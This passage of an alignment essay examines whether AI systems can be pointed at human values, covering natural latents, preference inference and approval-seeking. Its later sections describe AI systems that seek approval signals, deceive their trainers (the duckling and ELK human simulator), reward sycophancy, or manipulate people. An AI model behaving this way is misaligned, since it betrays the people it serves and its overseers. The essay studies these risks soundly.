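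Alfred Harwood argues against the hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He thinks systems that share concepts do so almost entirely because the systems are alike. In one of his examples, two programs that differ only in their goals play a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and the inner square black. If both programs have to be short, he expects the first to develop a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the inner square, with neither learning the other's. If he is right, an AI with different goals from ours might not have our concepts.

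Wentworth accepted that the systems need to live in mostly the same environment, but replied that they don't need similar goals, as long as their goals reward fairly general abilities and the systems acquire those abilities. A weaker or narrower system will use some of the natural abstractions and ignore the rest. He added that if capable systems with different goals failed to converge, that would falsify the hypothesis. Harwood's programs play one small game, so they don't test Wentworth's version, which is about minds that can do nearly anything, including the kind of AI that Christiano and Soares argued over.

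Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when such a match is certain. Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X1 and X2, and each explains them with a latent variable of their own. The theorem has three conditions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X1 and X2.
- Each latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so that X1 and X2 are independent once its value is known. This is mediation.
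- Alice could work out the value of her latent variable from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone. This is redundancy.

When all three hold, Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, so anyone who knew the value of his could calculate hers. This is because Bob's variable must capture all the information that X1 and X2 share, and hers is part of that information.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved that Alice can't have this guarantee without redundancy. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent variable, since X1 trivially accounts for its own connection with X2. If Alice couldn't work out her latent variable from X1, Bob's latent variable wouldn't determine hers.

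Temperature is their standard example of a variable that meets the conditions. Any small region of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same temperature reading, and once the temperature is known, distant regions are almost independent of each other. A mind that fully explained how the regions were connected would therefore need something equivalent to temperature, even if it had never learned the word.

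The doctor's concept of depression satisfies mediation but not redundancy. Whether a patient is depressed starts out uncertain by one bit, and knowing whether the patient sleeps still leaves 0.47 bits. The AI at the clinic plays Bob's role in the proof, because it explains hopelessness by sleeplessness alone. If there were twenty symptoms, each as reliable as these two and all independent given depression, either set of ten would leave less than 0.003 bits of uncertainty. Suppose an AI made the same predictions as the doctor about both sets, and had a latent variable that accounted for all the correlation between them. That variable would almost determine who was depressed. But if the psychologists are right that the symptoms cause one another, the symptoms won't be independent given depression, and the theorem guarantees nothing, however many symptoms there are.

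### Do human values meet the conditions?

The agreement condition is awkward for an AI that is useful because it predicts better than people do. It only has to hold for the two parts of the world in question, and people and AIs may well agree about trees and chairs. But two agents can approximately agree in their predictions and still have very different latent variables. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) describe a cable that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the cable copies messages perfectly and the other is almost certain that it outputs noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^-50. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, yet the first agent's latent variable contains a million bits and the second's contains none. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound for latent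 variables built in one particular way, but called it mediocre because the error grows with the number of variables.

Many of the things people care about probably come close enough. Whether somebody is alive affects their pulse, their speech and what their friends do next week, so an AI that predicted these things well would almost certainly distinguish the living from the dead. The hidden genocide is therefore not an obstacle of this kind, because even though the judge couldn't see it, the AI would have the concept of killing people and could look for cases. "Dignity" and "consent" seem less likely to qualify. Two people who know all the same facts can disagree about whether a patient consented, so two minds that predict the same facts won't necessarily reach the same answer.

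A person's values are also a latent variable in other people's models, and deferential care has to refer to them. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell claim that values are fictional in the way Harry Potter is. We can learn about them and use them to make predictions, but they aren't a physical object, and we only see them through our reward signals. Values could still meet the conditions. If someone's choices in their thirties and in their fifties each revealed the same values, and those values explained everything the two sets of choices had in common, the values would qualify as temperature does. Broad and stable wants, like wanting one's children to be safe, might come close. C's refusal of the amputation might not, since nothing else in his life need have revealed how he would respond to the proposal.

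Beren Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) suggests a more favourable answer for language models. He thinks human values are mostly socially constructed and exist mainly as webs of verbal associations, only loosely connected to innate drives. If so, they are to some extent natural abstractions within language, and a model that learned from what people write would pick them up. This fits the evidence from Llama, which could sort chatbot replies roughly as people do without being given any examples. But a concept can be a good abstraction within language even if it refers to nothing real. The concept of a ghost helps to predict what people write, and a language model can use the word as well as anyone, but a model that understood someone's wish to make ghosts happy still couldn't fulfil it, because there are no ghosts.

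Wentworth and Lorell take some encouragement from babies, who learn a new word from a few examples and so must already have a good idea of what it might mean. They also cite evidence that neural networks represent concepts people recognise. But they present the theorem as a guarantee that translation is possible in principle, and people still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables. Later work may cover more of what people value. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* describes Sam Eisenstat's theory of whole systems of latent variables, which includes natural latents as a special case. In a perfect condensation, the concept that covers a given set of observations, taken together with the broader concepts above it, matches its counterpart in any other perfect condensation. Eisenstat (2026), in *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, presented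 the theory as a way to explain why neural networks and people learn corresponding concepts. Neither theory yet shows that any particular human value qualifies.

### The cost of a translation

The pointers problem lengthens a pointer only where an AI's concepts differ from ours. There, the goal also needs a translation rule, and nobody knows how long that rule would be. If a thousand of the concepts people value were ambiguous in the way depression is, and each had three equally plausible readings, choosing one reading for every concept would take about 1,600 bits. That is far more than the 200 bits for a careful version of deference, but still tiny compared with a trillion parameters.

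A general rule could be much shorter. Demski's follow-up includes a version of this reply, in which the short goal is to cooperate with humans. On his account, the rule for difficult cases would be to translate in the way the person would endorse, which might add one more reference, or about 50 bits. However, "endorse" is also a concept from people's picture of themselves. If it means the same thing in the AI's model, the short rule works for everything else. If the AI's model splits it into what people would say after an hour's thought, after a lifetime's, or after talking to the AI, then the rule also needs translating.

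Much of this information may already be in the world model of an AI that has learned from human writing. Richard Ngo argued that an English sentence could be enough to identify what a concept refers to, though he treats getting an agent to care about it as a separate problem. Such an AI would know what the doctor means by depression as well as her colleagues do. It might even predict which symptoms she would choose if it explained the trial to her, and a goal could refer to that prediction without becoming much more complex. But a sceptic replied that an AI's concept behind a phrase may differ from ours. Its concept of a fusion power generator might include only what makes fusion efficient, while a person asking for one assumes it will be safe.

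A benefactor that borrows a human concept has the same problem. "Flourishing" is a latent variable in people's models, like "what she wants", and is no less likely to lack a clear counterpart in the AI's model. If both kinds of care need a translation rule of t bits, deference takes 200 + t bits and flourishing takes 100 + t, so the gap is still 100 bits. A benefactor that wants people to have what it likes can express much of its goal in its own terms. It would need to translate those likes only when its own model changed, as in de Blanc's corridor example.

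But a benefactor can leave the rule out more easily than a deferential helper can. If flourishing turns out to be five different things, a benefactor can pick any of them and still do people good by its own standard, even if that isn't the standard they had in mind. A helper that picked arbitrarily between hopelessness and sleeplessness would no longer be deferring to the doctor. It could ask her instead. This would add almost nothing to the length of its goal, because her answer would become part of what it knows about the world. But asking works only if she can understand the question, and the people in Demski's example can't, because they can think of depression only as a single condition.

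## Which people and which of their preferences the pointer picks out

Even if all of an AI's concepts matched ours, a goal of giving people what they want would leave open which people it covers and what counts as wanting. Suppose Ruth orders a coffee every morning and tells her friends every evening that she wants to quit. "What Ruth wants" could refer to any of these:

- her latest wish, taken literally, which is for a coffee
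- her stated preference, which is to quit
- her revealed preference, meaning whatever her choices imply, which is to go on drinking coffee
- her extrapolated volition, which could go either way

The four usually match when a lot is at stake. One participant in the 2023 argument between Christiano and Soares thought the wish not to die was so simple and deeply ingrained that an AI would find it using almost any method of judging what people want. The four differ more often on smaller things, and none of them is clearly the right one to serve.

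An AI can observe revealed preferences, but they can be a badly misleading guide to what people want. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get only two, although they understand the rule. If we went by their choices alone, we would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses this test to argue that preferences in the economist's sense are a poor definition of human values. Another of Sotala's examples is the addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, so Ruth could crave her coffee without enjoying it, and an AI couldn't tell this from her choices.

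Satisfying a preference is also different from pleasing the person who has it. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied when what the person prefers comes true, whether or not they find out or feel fulfilled. If Ruth prefers to quit, an AI that gets her to quit has satisfied her preference, even if she is miserable for a year.

### Power before wisdom

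Soares used the example of a baby to show how much depends on which preferences the pointer picks out. A baby wants milk, warmth and company, but it has neither stated nor revealed a preference about growing up. Soares asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy the baby's preferences would have it grow up. Extrapolated volition doesn't settle this easily, because a baby that knew more and thought longer would no longer be a baby. It could become any of many adults who want different things, so the AI would have to choose an upbringing before it could work out what the baby would want.

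Adults do have stated preferences, but granting them can also go wrong. Soares imagined an AI that spends a trillionth of its resources granting people's wishes, with only the most careful and conscientious people managing to wish for things that leave them alive and well. He thought that if people get power before wisdom, doing what they ask can easily wreck them. Many teenagers, for example, have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to one permanently if they could. Soares thought even well-meaning humans would struggle to grant an alien species' wishes in a way that went well for it, unless they extrapolated what the aliens would want.

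Christiano answered that a helper can ask people and respect their autonomy, but his answer was only about avoiding outcomes that the creatures themselves would consider as bad as death. He wrote that attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve respecting their local preferences, those about what is happening to them now. This does little to help the teenager, who exercises his autonomy by committing himself and whose local preference is to go ahead.

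Another participant suggested that a helper who was afraid of ruining the aliens could leave them alone and give them neither power nor wisdom. Somebody else proposed non-intervention as a first approximation of the right kind of kindness. The AI would treat a person and their surroundings as a closed system, let it run, and then work out which outside influences the person could be exposed to without being corrupted. The teenager couldn't make his philosophy permanent if nobody gave him the means. But an AI that never intervenes isn't helping anyone, and once it intervenes, it again needs to know which of a person's preferences to follow.

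The number of possible readings adds little to the length of a goal. If the model already represents them all, choosing among four takes 2 bits and choosing among a thousand takes about 10. Soares was worried about the odds that training would produce the right reading. If a thousand readings were equally likely and people would fare well under only one, the chance of getting that one would be 1 in 1,000, however short its description.

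### Letting people's own reflection decide

The participant who would leave the aliens alone also let each person define what "doing right by" them means. He asked why, if he really cares about what an alien wants, he can't also care about how the alien would choose to reflect on it. A helper with this goal doesn't need its own theory of which preferences matter, because each person supplies one.

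We can test this on Ruth. Her present view, R0, is that she ought to make up her mind by sleeping on it and talking to her sister. Her sister might persuade her to trust medical research over family advice, which gives a new view, R1. Following R1 could lead to R2, and so on. Each view determines the next, so the helper doesn't need to add anything after R0. But the process can't supply R0 itself, because it starts from R0.

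Ruth has more than one candidate for R0. In the evening she might say that a friend who did right by her would hide the coffee, and in the morning that a friend would mind their own business. Whether her later views all favour quitting may depend on which of these views the helper starts from. The regress therefore ends only if the goal includes a starting rule, such as "begin with what she would say today if someone asked her calmly, and stop when her answer no longer changes". Such a rule could be short, perhaps one or two more references at 50 bits each.

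The rule would work for most adults. It gives no answer for the baby, who has no view about what doing right by it would mean, so the helper would have to use some other standard, much as parents do. The teenager's R0 may be "never reconsider", which would stop the process immediately. The participant acknowledged that his idea was either as simple as it looked or sensitive to "weird hyperparameters" that he wasn't sure he cared about. Ruth will probably be fine under any reasonable starting rule, but what happens to the baby depends almost entirely on those hyperparameters.

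### Who "they" are

A goal of giving people what they want also has to specify who those people are. Habryka, who had called "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" a deceptively simple phrase, compared it to what a person from a pre-modern society might say on finding it strange that people in the future would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People stopped providing for the gods because they learned more about the world and no longer used "god" as a concept to decide what to care about, not because they became harsher. Habryka expected that an AI would likewise stop using the concepts in his phrase as it learned more.

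Each of the words needs interpretation. "Agent" requires a boundary between things that want something and things that don't. One participant said he felt obliged to respect the intentions of bacterial genomes, and that bacteria should survive but go vegan. Habryka wasn't sure what it means for even a rat to want something, and could imagine that on reflection he would care about an idealised rat that wasn't much like any real one. "Existing" gives creatures alive now priority over all those that could live instead, and Habryka thought it likely that he would eventually stop giving existing creatures special consideration. "Weak" is relative, since humans are weak compared with a superintelligence but strong compared with cows. "Preferences" could mean any of the things on Ruth's list.

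Christiano did not believe that people would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures after reflecting for a long time. Another participant expected most humans and most aliens to keep wanting to preserve anyone who did not want to stop existing. Nobody in the discussion had much evidence for these predictions. Habryka answered that ways of caring about others vary so much that he probably wouldn't endorse what many other humans would arrive at, let alone what an AI would.

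A different reply was that a nice person doesn't try to be as nice as possible. Somebody who searched for whatever scored highest on their own idea of kindness would be drawn to the cases where that idea is least clear, such as bacteria or idealised rats. Ordinary kindness mostly involves clear cases, and a living adult who asks not to be killed is one of the clearest. This reply helps if an AI cares about people in the ordinary way, but an AI powerful enough to redesign the Earth will face the unclear cases even if it doesn't look for them.

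### Writing the pointer from nothing

Preference utilitarians, who think we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, have the same difficulty. The blogger niplav (2023) complains that most versions of the view don't specify which physical structures have preferences or where in the world those preferences are. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to solve this with a formula. If the formula worked, it would point to what everyone wants without relying on a world model that contains the concepts of a person or a preference.

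Oesterheld's world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each have one of a few possible states and change at every time step according to a fixed rule. It contains no agents, only patterns of cells. For any pattern s that exists at some time, and any utility function u, which gives a number to every possible history of the world, he defines the degree to which s wants u as a probability:

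P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

This is Bayes' theorem. P(s | u) is the chance that an approximately rational agent would choose to put s there if it wanted to maximise u. P(u) is how plausible the goal u is to begin with, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals with shorter descriptions. P(s) is the overall chance of the pattern s. The welfare of s in a history h is then the sum of P(u | s) · u(h) over all utility functions u. The total to maximise is the sum of welfare over every pattern at every time.

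The formula excludes some silly answers about what an object wants. Most objects increase disorder, for example, so somebody who wanted disorder could have chosen almost any object and had little reason to pick a given one. P(s | u) is therefore small, and the object doesn't count as wanting disorder. For a pattern that wants nothing, the formula should put nearly all the probability on a utility function that gives every history the same value, so the pattern won't affect any decision.

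But the formula includes things that most people would leave out. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an agent that wanted a room kept at 20 degrees would choose a particular thermostat one time in a thousand, while an agent that didn't care what happened would choose it one time in a billion. Suppose also that the prior probability is one in a thousand for the goal of 20 degrees and one half for not caring. The odds that the thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees are then 2,000 to 1, and its welfare goes into the sum along with Ruth's. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and says this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula even in principle.

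Oesterheld also leaves several choices open. Defining P(s | u) exactly requires settling what rational choice is, which decision theorists still dispute. Multiplying a utility function by two leaves a creature's preferences unchanged but doubles their weight in the sum, and he doesn't try to solve this problem. The sum may also be infinite or depend on the order of addition.

Even so, the whole definition takes only a few lines and mentions neither humans nor brains, so a pointer written from scratch can be short. The problem is that an AI using it would have to serve thermostats as well as people, and would infer Ruth's preferences by assuming that she is roughly rational and that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones, the two assumptions people most often suggest for inferring values from behaviour.

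### Ruth's behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI can infer about a person's preferences without assuming that the person is rational. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. The person's behaviour in every possible situation is then π = p(R). The AI observes π and tries to work out p and R.

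This is impossible without further assumptions, because every R fits. For any values at all, there is a planner that turns them into exactly what the person does. Ruth's behaviour includes what she says as well as what she orders, and all of these accounts predict both:

| What Ruth values | How she turns her values into actions |
| --- | --- |
| Quitting | Speaks sincerely, but is weak-willed at the counter |
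| Coffee and her friends' approval | Orders what she likes and says what they want to hear |
| Nothing | Behaves exactly as she does, whatever her values are |
| Doing exactly what she does at each moment | Always takes the action she values most |
| Not doing what she does at each moment | Always takes the action she values least |
| Never quitting | Reverses every goal, then pursues the result with a weak will |

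More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI already knows what Ruth would do in every situation. Whatever plan the AI adopts, her behaviour can't rule out values that would make that plan at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because it favours the wrong ones. Any program that prints p and R can be made to produce π by adding a step that applies p to R. So no pair that fits Ruth can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. The third, fourth and fifth accounts in the table come close to that minimum, because each consists of a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of code. An account that people would recognise has to add information about her mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for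 chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify that this is a bias and how large it is, whereas an account in which Ruth values nothing implies that she never makes a mistake.

The sixth account is even more troubling. It is the realistic account of Ruth with a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner, which adds only a few bits. A preference for simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes what Ruth wants from the exact opposite.

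Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the empty accounts are nearly as short as possible, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjectured that the realistic account is much longer. In support, they point to the amount of detail in human biases and to variation in judgements of rationality. In one comparison they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also note that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple account of human rationality.

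A critic replied that the realistic account might be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. If Ruth's brain contains something like values and a way of acting on them, any short description of what she does may have to include both. The empty accounts would need that description too, so they would be slightly longer than the realistic one. He also thought the argument proved too much. One could equally propose that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a list of everything that happens, yet physicists still separate laws from starting conditions.

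A commenter answered that physics probably follows simple laws that hold for any starting conditions, but that it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads they were trying to maximise. The critic partly agreed. He expected a good theory of the brain to have many components, with no obvious division into values and planning, and he thought people would have to argue about which components an AI should serve. So his objection weakens the conjecture that the realistic account is long, but he wouldn't rely on simplicity alone either. The objection also doesn't rule out the account with two minus signs.

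An AI might do better by looking inside Ruth's head. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are good enough to win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, though she wants opposite outcomes. If we could read the program her brain was running, we could see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when her chances are good or when they are bad. But we would have to know that a particular variable represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labeled.

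### What a model trained on text adds

The theorem applies to people too, yet they constantly judge each other's values and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these by observation alone. Armstrong later told the critic that separating values from mistakes is simple only for someone who understands other minds the way humans do. The realistic account of Ruth may therefore have high complexity K but low complexity conditional on the world model, if that model contains this understanding.

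A language model probably has much of it, because people constantly write things like "she keeps buying coffee even though she's trying to quit". The theorem still applies in one respect, because writing is behaviour and no amount of it can prove that people's verdicts about each other are correct. But a goal doesn't need to contain a proof. It could refer to what people who knew Ruth would ordinarily say she wanted, which might take one more reference, or about 50 bits. Observation can't supply the assumption that favours this reference over the empty accounts, so that assumption has to come from training or from the developers.

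Some evidence suggests that models share people's assumptions, including the false one that people are more rational than they really are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five language models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, on thousands of problems with known human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. The correlation for people's actual choices was only 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to the human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

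Liu and colleagues then gave the models descriptions of 47 choices and asked what each one revealed about the chooser's preferences. Psychologists had already put these cases to people, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with the people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally when interpreting their actions. So the model seems to have learned how people infer wants from choices, including this error. Such a model might tend to infer from Ruth's repeated orders that she wants the coffee, as a stranger in the queue might.

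The models in that study are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than a routine errand, as people do. According to the theory Sun and colleagues were testing, people do this because a treat makes them more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. In the models whose sensitivities they could measure, both shifts appeared in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type. However, the models were choosing for themselves, and a model could understand how people shop without making the same choices.

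Pointing at people's judgement also gives no single answer when people disagree. Ruth's sister may think Ruth is addicted to coffee, while the man who runs the café may think she enjoys it but feels she shouldn't. A model that had learned both opinions would still have to choose whose judgement to use.

### Wants that follow from other wants

A helper can sometimes settle such a disagreement by asking why Ruth wants to quit. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people's values are much more predictable than they look because most of them serve other values. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because nearly everyone values things like their health. Similarly, if Miriam gets a flu vaccine, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu and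 predict from that what she will think of other ways to avoid it. An ordinary utility function records that she values both getting the vaccine and avoiding the flu, but not that she values the first for the sake of the second.

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is the value it has for its own sake, r(o), plus its impact on everything else the person cares about:

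V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The impact on x is how much the person believes o changes the chance of x, multiplied by how much better x is than its absence. Suppose Ruth values the taste of coffee at 2, being alert at 10 and a bad night at −20. She believes that coffee raises her chance of being alert from 60 to 90 per cent, which contributes 3, and her chance of a bad night from 20 to 50 per cent, which contributes −6. The total is 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, so she wants to quit.

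Knowing the reasons for people's preferences also helps when the world changes. Sotala describes how American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, this would have made every long flight a trespass, so Congress made the airways public and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. An AI that knew why landowners wanted to own the sky above them could have predicted that most would accept the change, but one that knew only that they wanted it couldn't have.

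This structure shortens a full description of what people want, since an AI that had the basic values could derive the rest from its world model. That reduces the advantage of a pointer. A benefactor could save space in the same way, by listing a few basic goods and deriving the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because inferring Miriam's basic values from her vaccination requires assuming that she acts fairly sensibly on her beliefs.

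It also shows where two readings of Ruth's wants differ. Suppose she is wrong about her sleep, and a morning coffee raises her chance of a bad night only from 20 to 25 per cent. The loss from bad sleep then falls from 6 to 1, and the total rises to 4. Ruth wants to quit coffee, but if she had accurate beliefs and the same basic values, she would want to keep drinking it. De Font-Reaulx ends with the reverse case, a man who smokes only because he believes it hardly affects his health. He leaves open whether an AI should help the man smoke.

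The obvious thing to do is tell the smoker the facts. If he believes them, what he wants will match what he would want with accurate beliefs, at least on this point, and the AI will no longer have to choose between the two. If he doesn't believe them, the two will still conflict, and an AI that goes by what he would want with accurate beliefs will act against what he says he wants.

Mistakes in planning cause more trouble, because telling Ruth that she is weak-willed won't make her strong-willed. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI perfectly serving an irrational person's values has a reason to take control of that person. If Ruth really wants to quit and keeps failing, she does worse by her own values when the AI leaves her alone than when it manipulates, drugs or operates on her so that she quits. They proposed that an AI overrides someone's values when it puts the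 person in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly. By that definition, an AI that declines to make Ruth perfectly rational overrides her values too.

They attribute this to the lack of "mental integrity" and "self-determination" in their formalism. Christiano relied on self-determination when he argued that a helper needn't extrapolate anyone's volition. If a goal has to refer to self-determination separately, the careful version of deference might grow by another 50 bits, from 200 to 250.

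## Caring about what people value or about signs of their approval

Even if developers settled which of Ruth's preferences an AI should serve, they would still have to make it care about those preferences rather than something close to them. When Ruth gets what she wants, she usually says thank you, gives a good rating and reports that she is satisfied. An AI that cared only about these signs could do everything its trainers reward. So training could produce the wrong pointer even if the correct one is short.

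### The button and the fusion generator

Richard Ngo thought Wentworth's pointers problem combined two tasks, finding what a concept refers to and making an AI care about it. He called the second the motivation problem. He imagined a long conversation with an alien that ends with both sides agreeing on what "human happiness" refers to. The alien may still not care at all whether humans are happy. Ngo thought this was very different from the problem with a child who believes in ghosts.

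Wentworth answered with an example in which developers train an AI to maximise how often a certain person presses a button. The person offers to press it in exchange for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person means, but it will still hand over a design with bad side effects if the person is unlikely to notice them before pressing the button.

Ngo objected that on this view, what counts as a pointer depends on how one can motivate the AI. For example, one alien might obey any command it understands, so a precise English phrase would be enough. Others might need rewards for good examples, brain surgery, or thousands of years of selective breeding. Wentworth thought the same difficulty came up each time. The command has to cover whatever the alien wouldn't guess, the rewards have to go to the right thing in every respect that matters, and the surgeon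 has to find the right neurons.

They disagreed mostly about what to call the problem, but Ngo's division shows a gap in the reply about pointers. Even if a model already has a concept and a reference to it is short, we still know little about whether training will connect the model's motives to that concept. Language models are most like the alien that needs rewards for examples, and the same examples reward both serving Ruth's wants and winning her approval.

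Another commenter doubted that the rewards have to be right in every respect, since the human reward system is crude and people still acquire values. Wentworth replied that developers need to know which values they want an AI to end up with, however they train it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the rewards must be right in every respect. Parents reward children for pleasing them, yet many children grow up caring about more than praise.

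### The duckling

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger uses a duckling to explain why a correct pointer may be hard to learn. The duckling has no built-in description of its mother. It follows the first thing it sees after hatching, a very short pointer that usually picks out the right bird. But if a person raises the duckling, it follows the person. Finding out later which duck laid the egg doesn't change this, because the duckling cares about whatever it saw first.

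Suppose someone tries to train the mistake away. With made-up numbers, "the first thing you see" might fail in one nest out of 100, "the first duck you see" in one out of 10,000, and "the duck sitting on the nest" in one out of a million. The trainer would need about 100 nests to discover the first fault, 10,000 to discover the second, and a million to discover the third, and each correction would improve the results less than the one before. This is why Hubinger expects a long path to the right pointer, even though the pointer itself may be short.

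Hubinger's deceptive model avoids these corrections. A duckling that faked devotion to keep getting fed would switch to the real mother as soon as it realised which bird the trainer meant.

An audience member asked whether the reward itself would be the simplest thing to point to. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because "the reward" could mean the result of a mathematical function or the number stored in certain transistors, and both are complicated to specify in terms of the world the AI deals with. He expected the simplest pointer to refer to something the AI already thinks about, such as people. Trainers could also change the stored number without changing people's instructions, and penalise an AI that followed the number.

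Both reasons are weaker against a pointer to approval. Approval is something people do, so an AI that has learned about people will have the concept. Trainers also can't easily penalise an AI for seeking their approval, because the reward usually depends on that approval.

### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, gives a more exact version of the problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage will still look fine, but the AI's internal state may represent the diamond as gone. The developers train a "reporter", an extra part that reads this internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still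 there, using cases where people are confident of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator looks up what the AI's model represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers as long as people believe the truth in every training case. But when the thief puts up the picture, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

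A preference for short descriptions could wrongly favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The direct translator must convert the AI's concepts into human ones, and the conversion may get longer as the AI's model grows richer and less like ours. The human simulator needs only an account of how people form beliefs, which stays the same however sophisticated the AI becomes. In the terms used for the pointers problem, the direct translator includes a translation rule of t bits, which the human simulator doesn't need because it works with people's concepts from the start. If the AI has learned from human writing how people judge what they see, a reference to that knowledge might take only about 50 bits.

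The direct translator could still be shorter if the AI's concepts already match ours, since t would then be close to zero. Such a match is plausible for the concept of a diamond, but less so for the concept of what somebody wants. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered favouring reporters that compute quickly, because simulating a person takes computation. But they could imagine an AI whose model was so complicated that translating it would take even more.

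Training an AI to care about C, the patient who refused an amputation, could likewise produce an AI that aims at what C wants or one that aims at what C will say when asked about his treatment. Neither AI would amputate his foot if he was certain to object. But if he was tired and confused and would probably agree to anything by the evening, the second AI might wait until then to ask.

### What a grader's mistakes are worth in bits

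We have assumed so far that the trainers are always right, so only the length of the two goals could favour one over the other. Real trainers make mistakes, and some of these mistakes favour the pointer to approval.

Suppose people grade 10,000 answers and get 1 per cent of them wrong in ways a model could predict, for example because they like flattery or don't check references. The goal of pleasing the graders accounts for all 10,000 verdicts. The goal of giving people what they want accounts for 9,900, so a description of the verdicts based on it also has to list the 100 exceptions. With n verdicts and a share q of predictable mistakes, the list takes about

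n · [q log2(1/q) + (1 − q) log2(1/(1 − q))]

bits, which gives these figures for 10,000 verdicts:

| Predictable mistakes | Extra bits for the goal of giving people what they want |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| 0.1% | 114 |
| 1% | 808 |
| 5% | 2,864 |

The careful version of deference came to about 200 bits in total, so at a mistake rate of 1 per cent the exceptions take four times as many bits as the goal itself. More data of the same quality increases this disadvantage, because the list of exceptions grows in proportion to the number of verdicts. The disadvantage would exist even without a bias towards simplicity, because a model that gives the better answer in the 100 cases the graders got wrong earns less reward. Unpredictable mistakes, such as slips of the mouse, favour neither goal, because a model whose goal was to please the graders couldn't predict them either.

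Graders make predictable mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that matches the user's views, and sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a false belief to a correct one. Training a model on such comparisons rewards sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

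### What GPT-4's answers did and didn't settle

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a debate about how much of the alignment problem language models had already solved. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he wrote that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had treated specifying human values as a major difficulty. By then, GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Developers could ask it about an outcome and use the answer. Barnett thought this was real progress on that difficulty and should make the institute's researchers somewhat more optimistic. He wasn't claiming that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, or that a model that understood human values would therefore act on them.

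Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He had been talking about getting something into an AI's preferences, which he considered a separate and much harder problem than getting it into the AI's predictions. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because something complicated is harder to put into an AI's preferences than a single bit.

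The reply about pointers challenges that last step, because the AI's preferences would only have to contain a short reference to what people value. But the AI also has the concept of "what people approve of", and GPT-4's good answers are equally good evidence of that concept. When GPT-4 condemns a cruel act, it might be judging the act or predicting what people would write about it.

Barnett's point matters more for the graders. A model that judges outcomes as well as people do can check far more answers than people have time for, which should reduce the share of predictable mistakes. But the model will still make the mistakes it learned from people, and the AI in training could learn to please this new grader instead of the old one.

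### Agreement with the user

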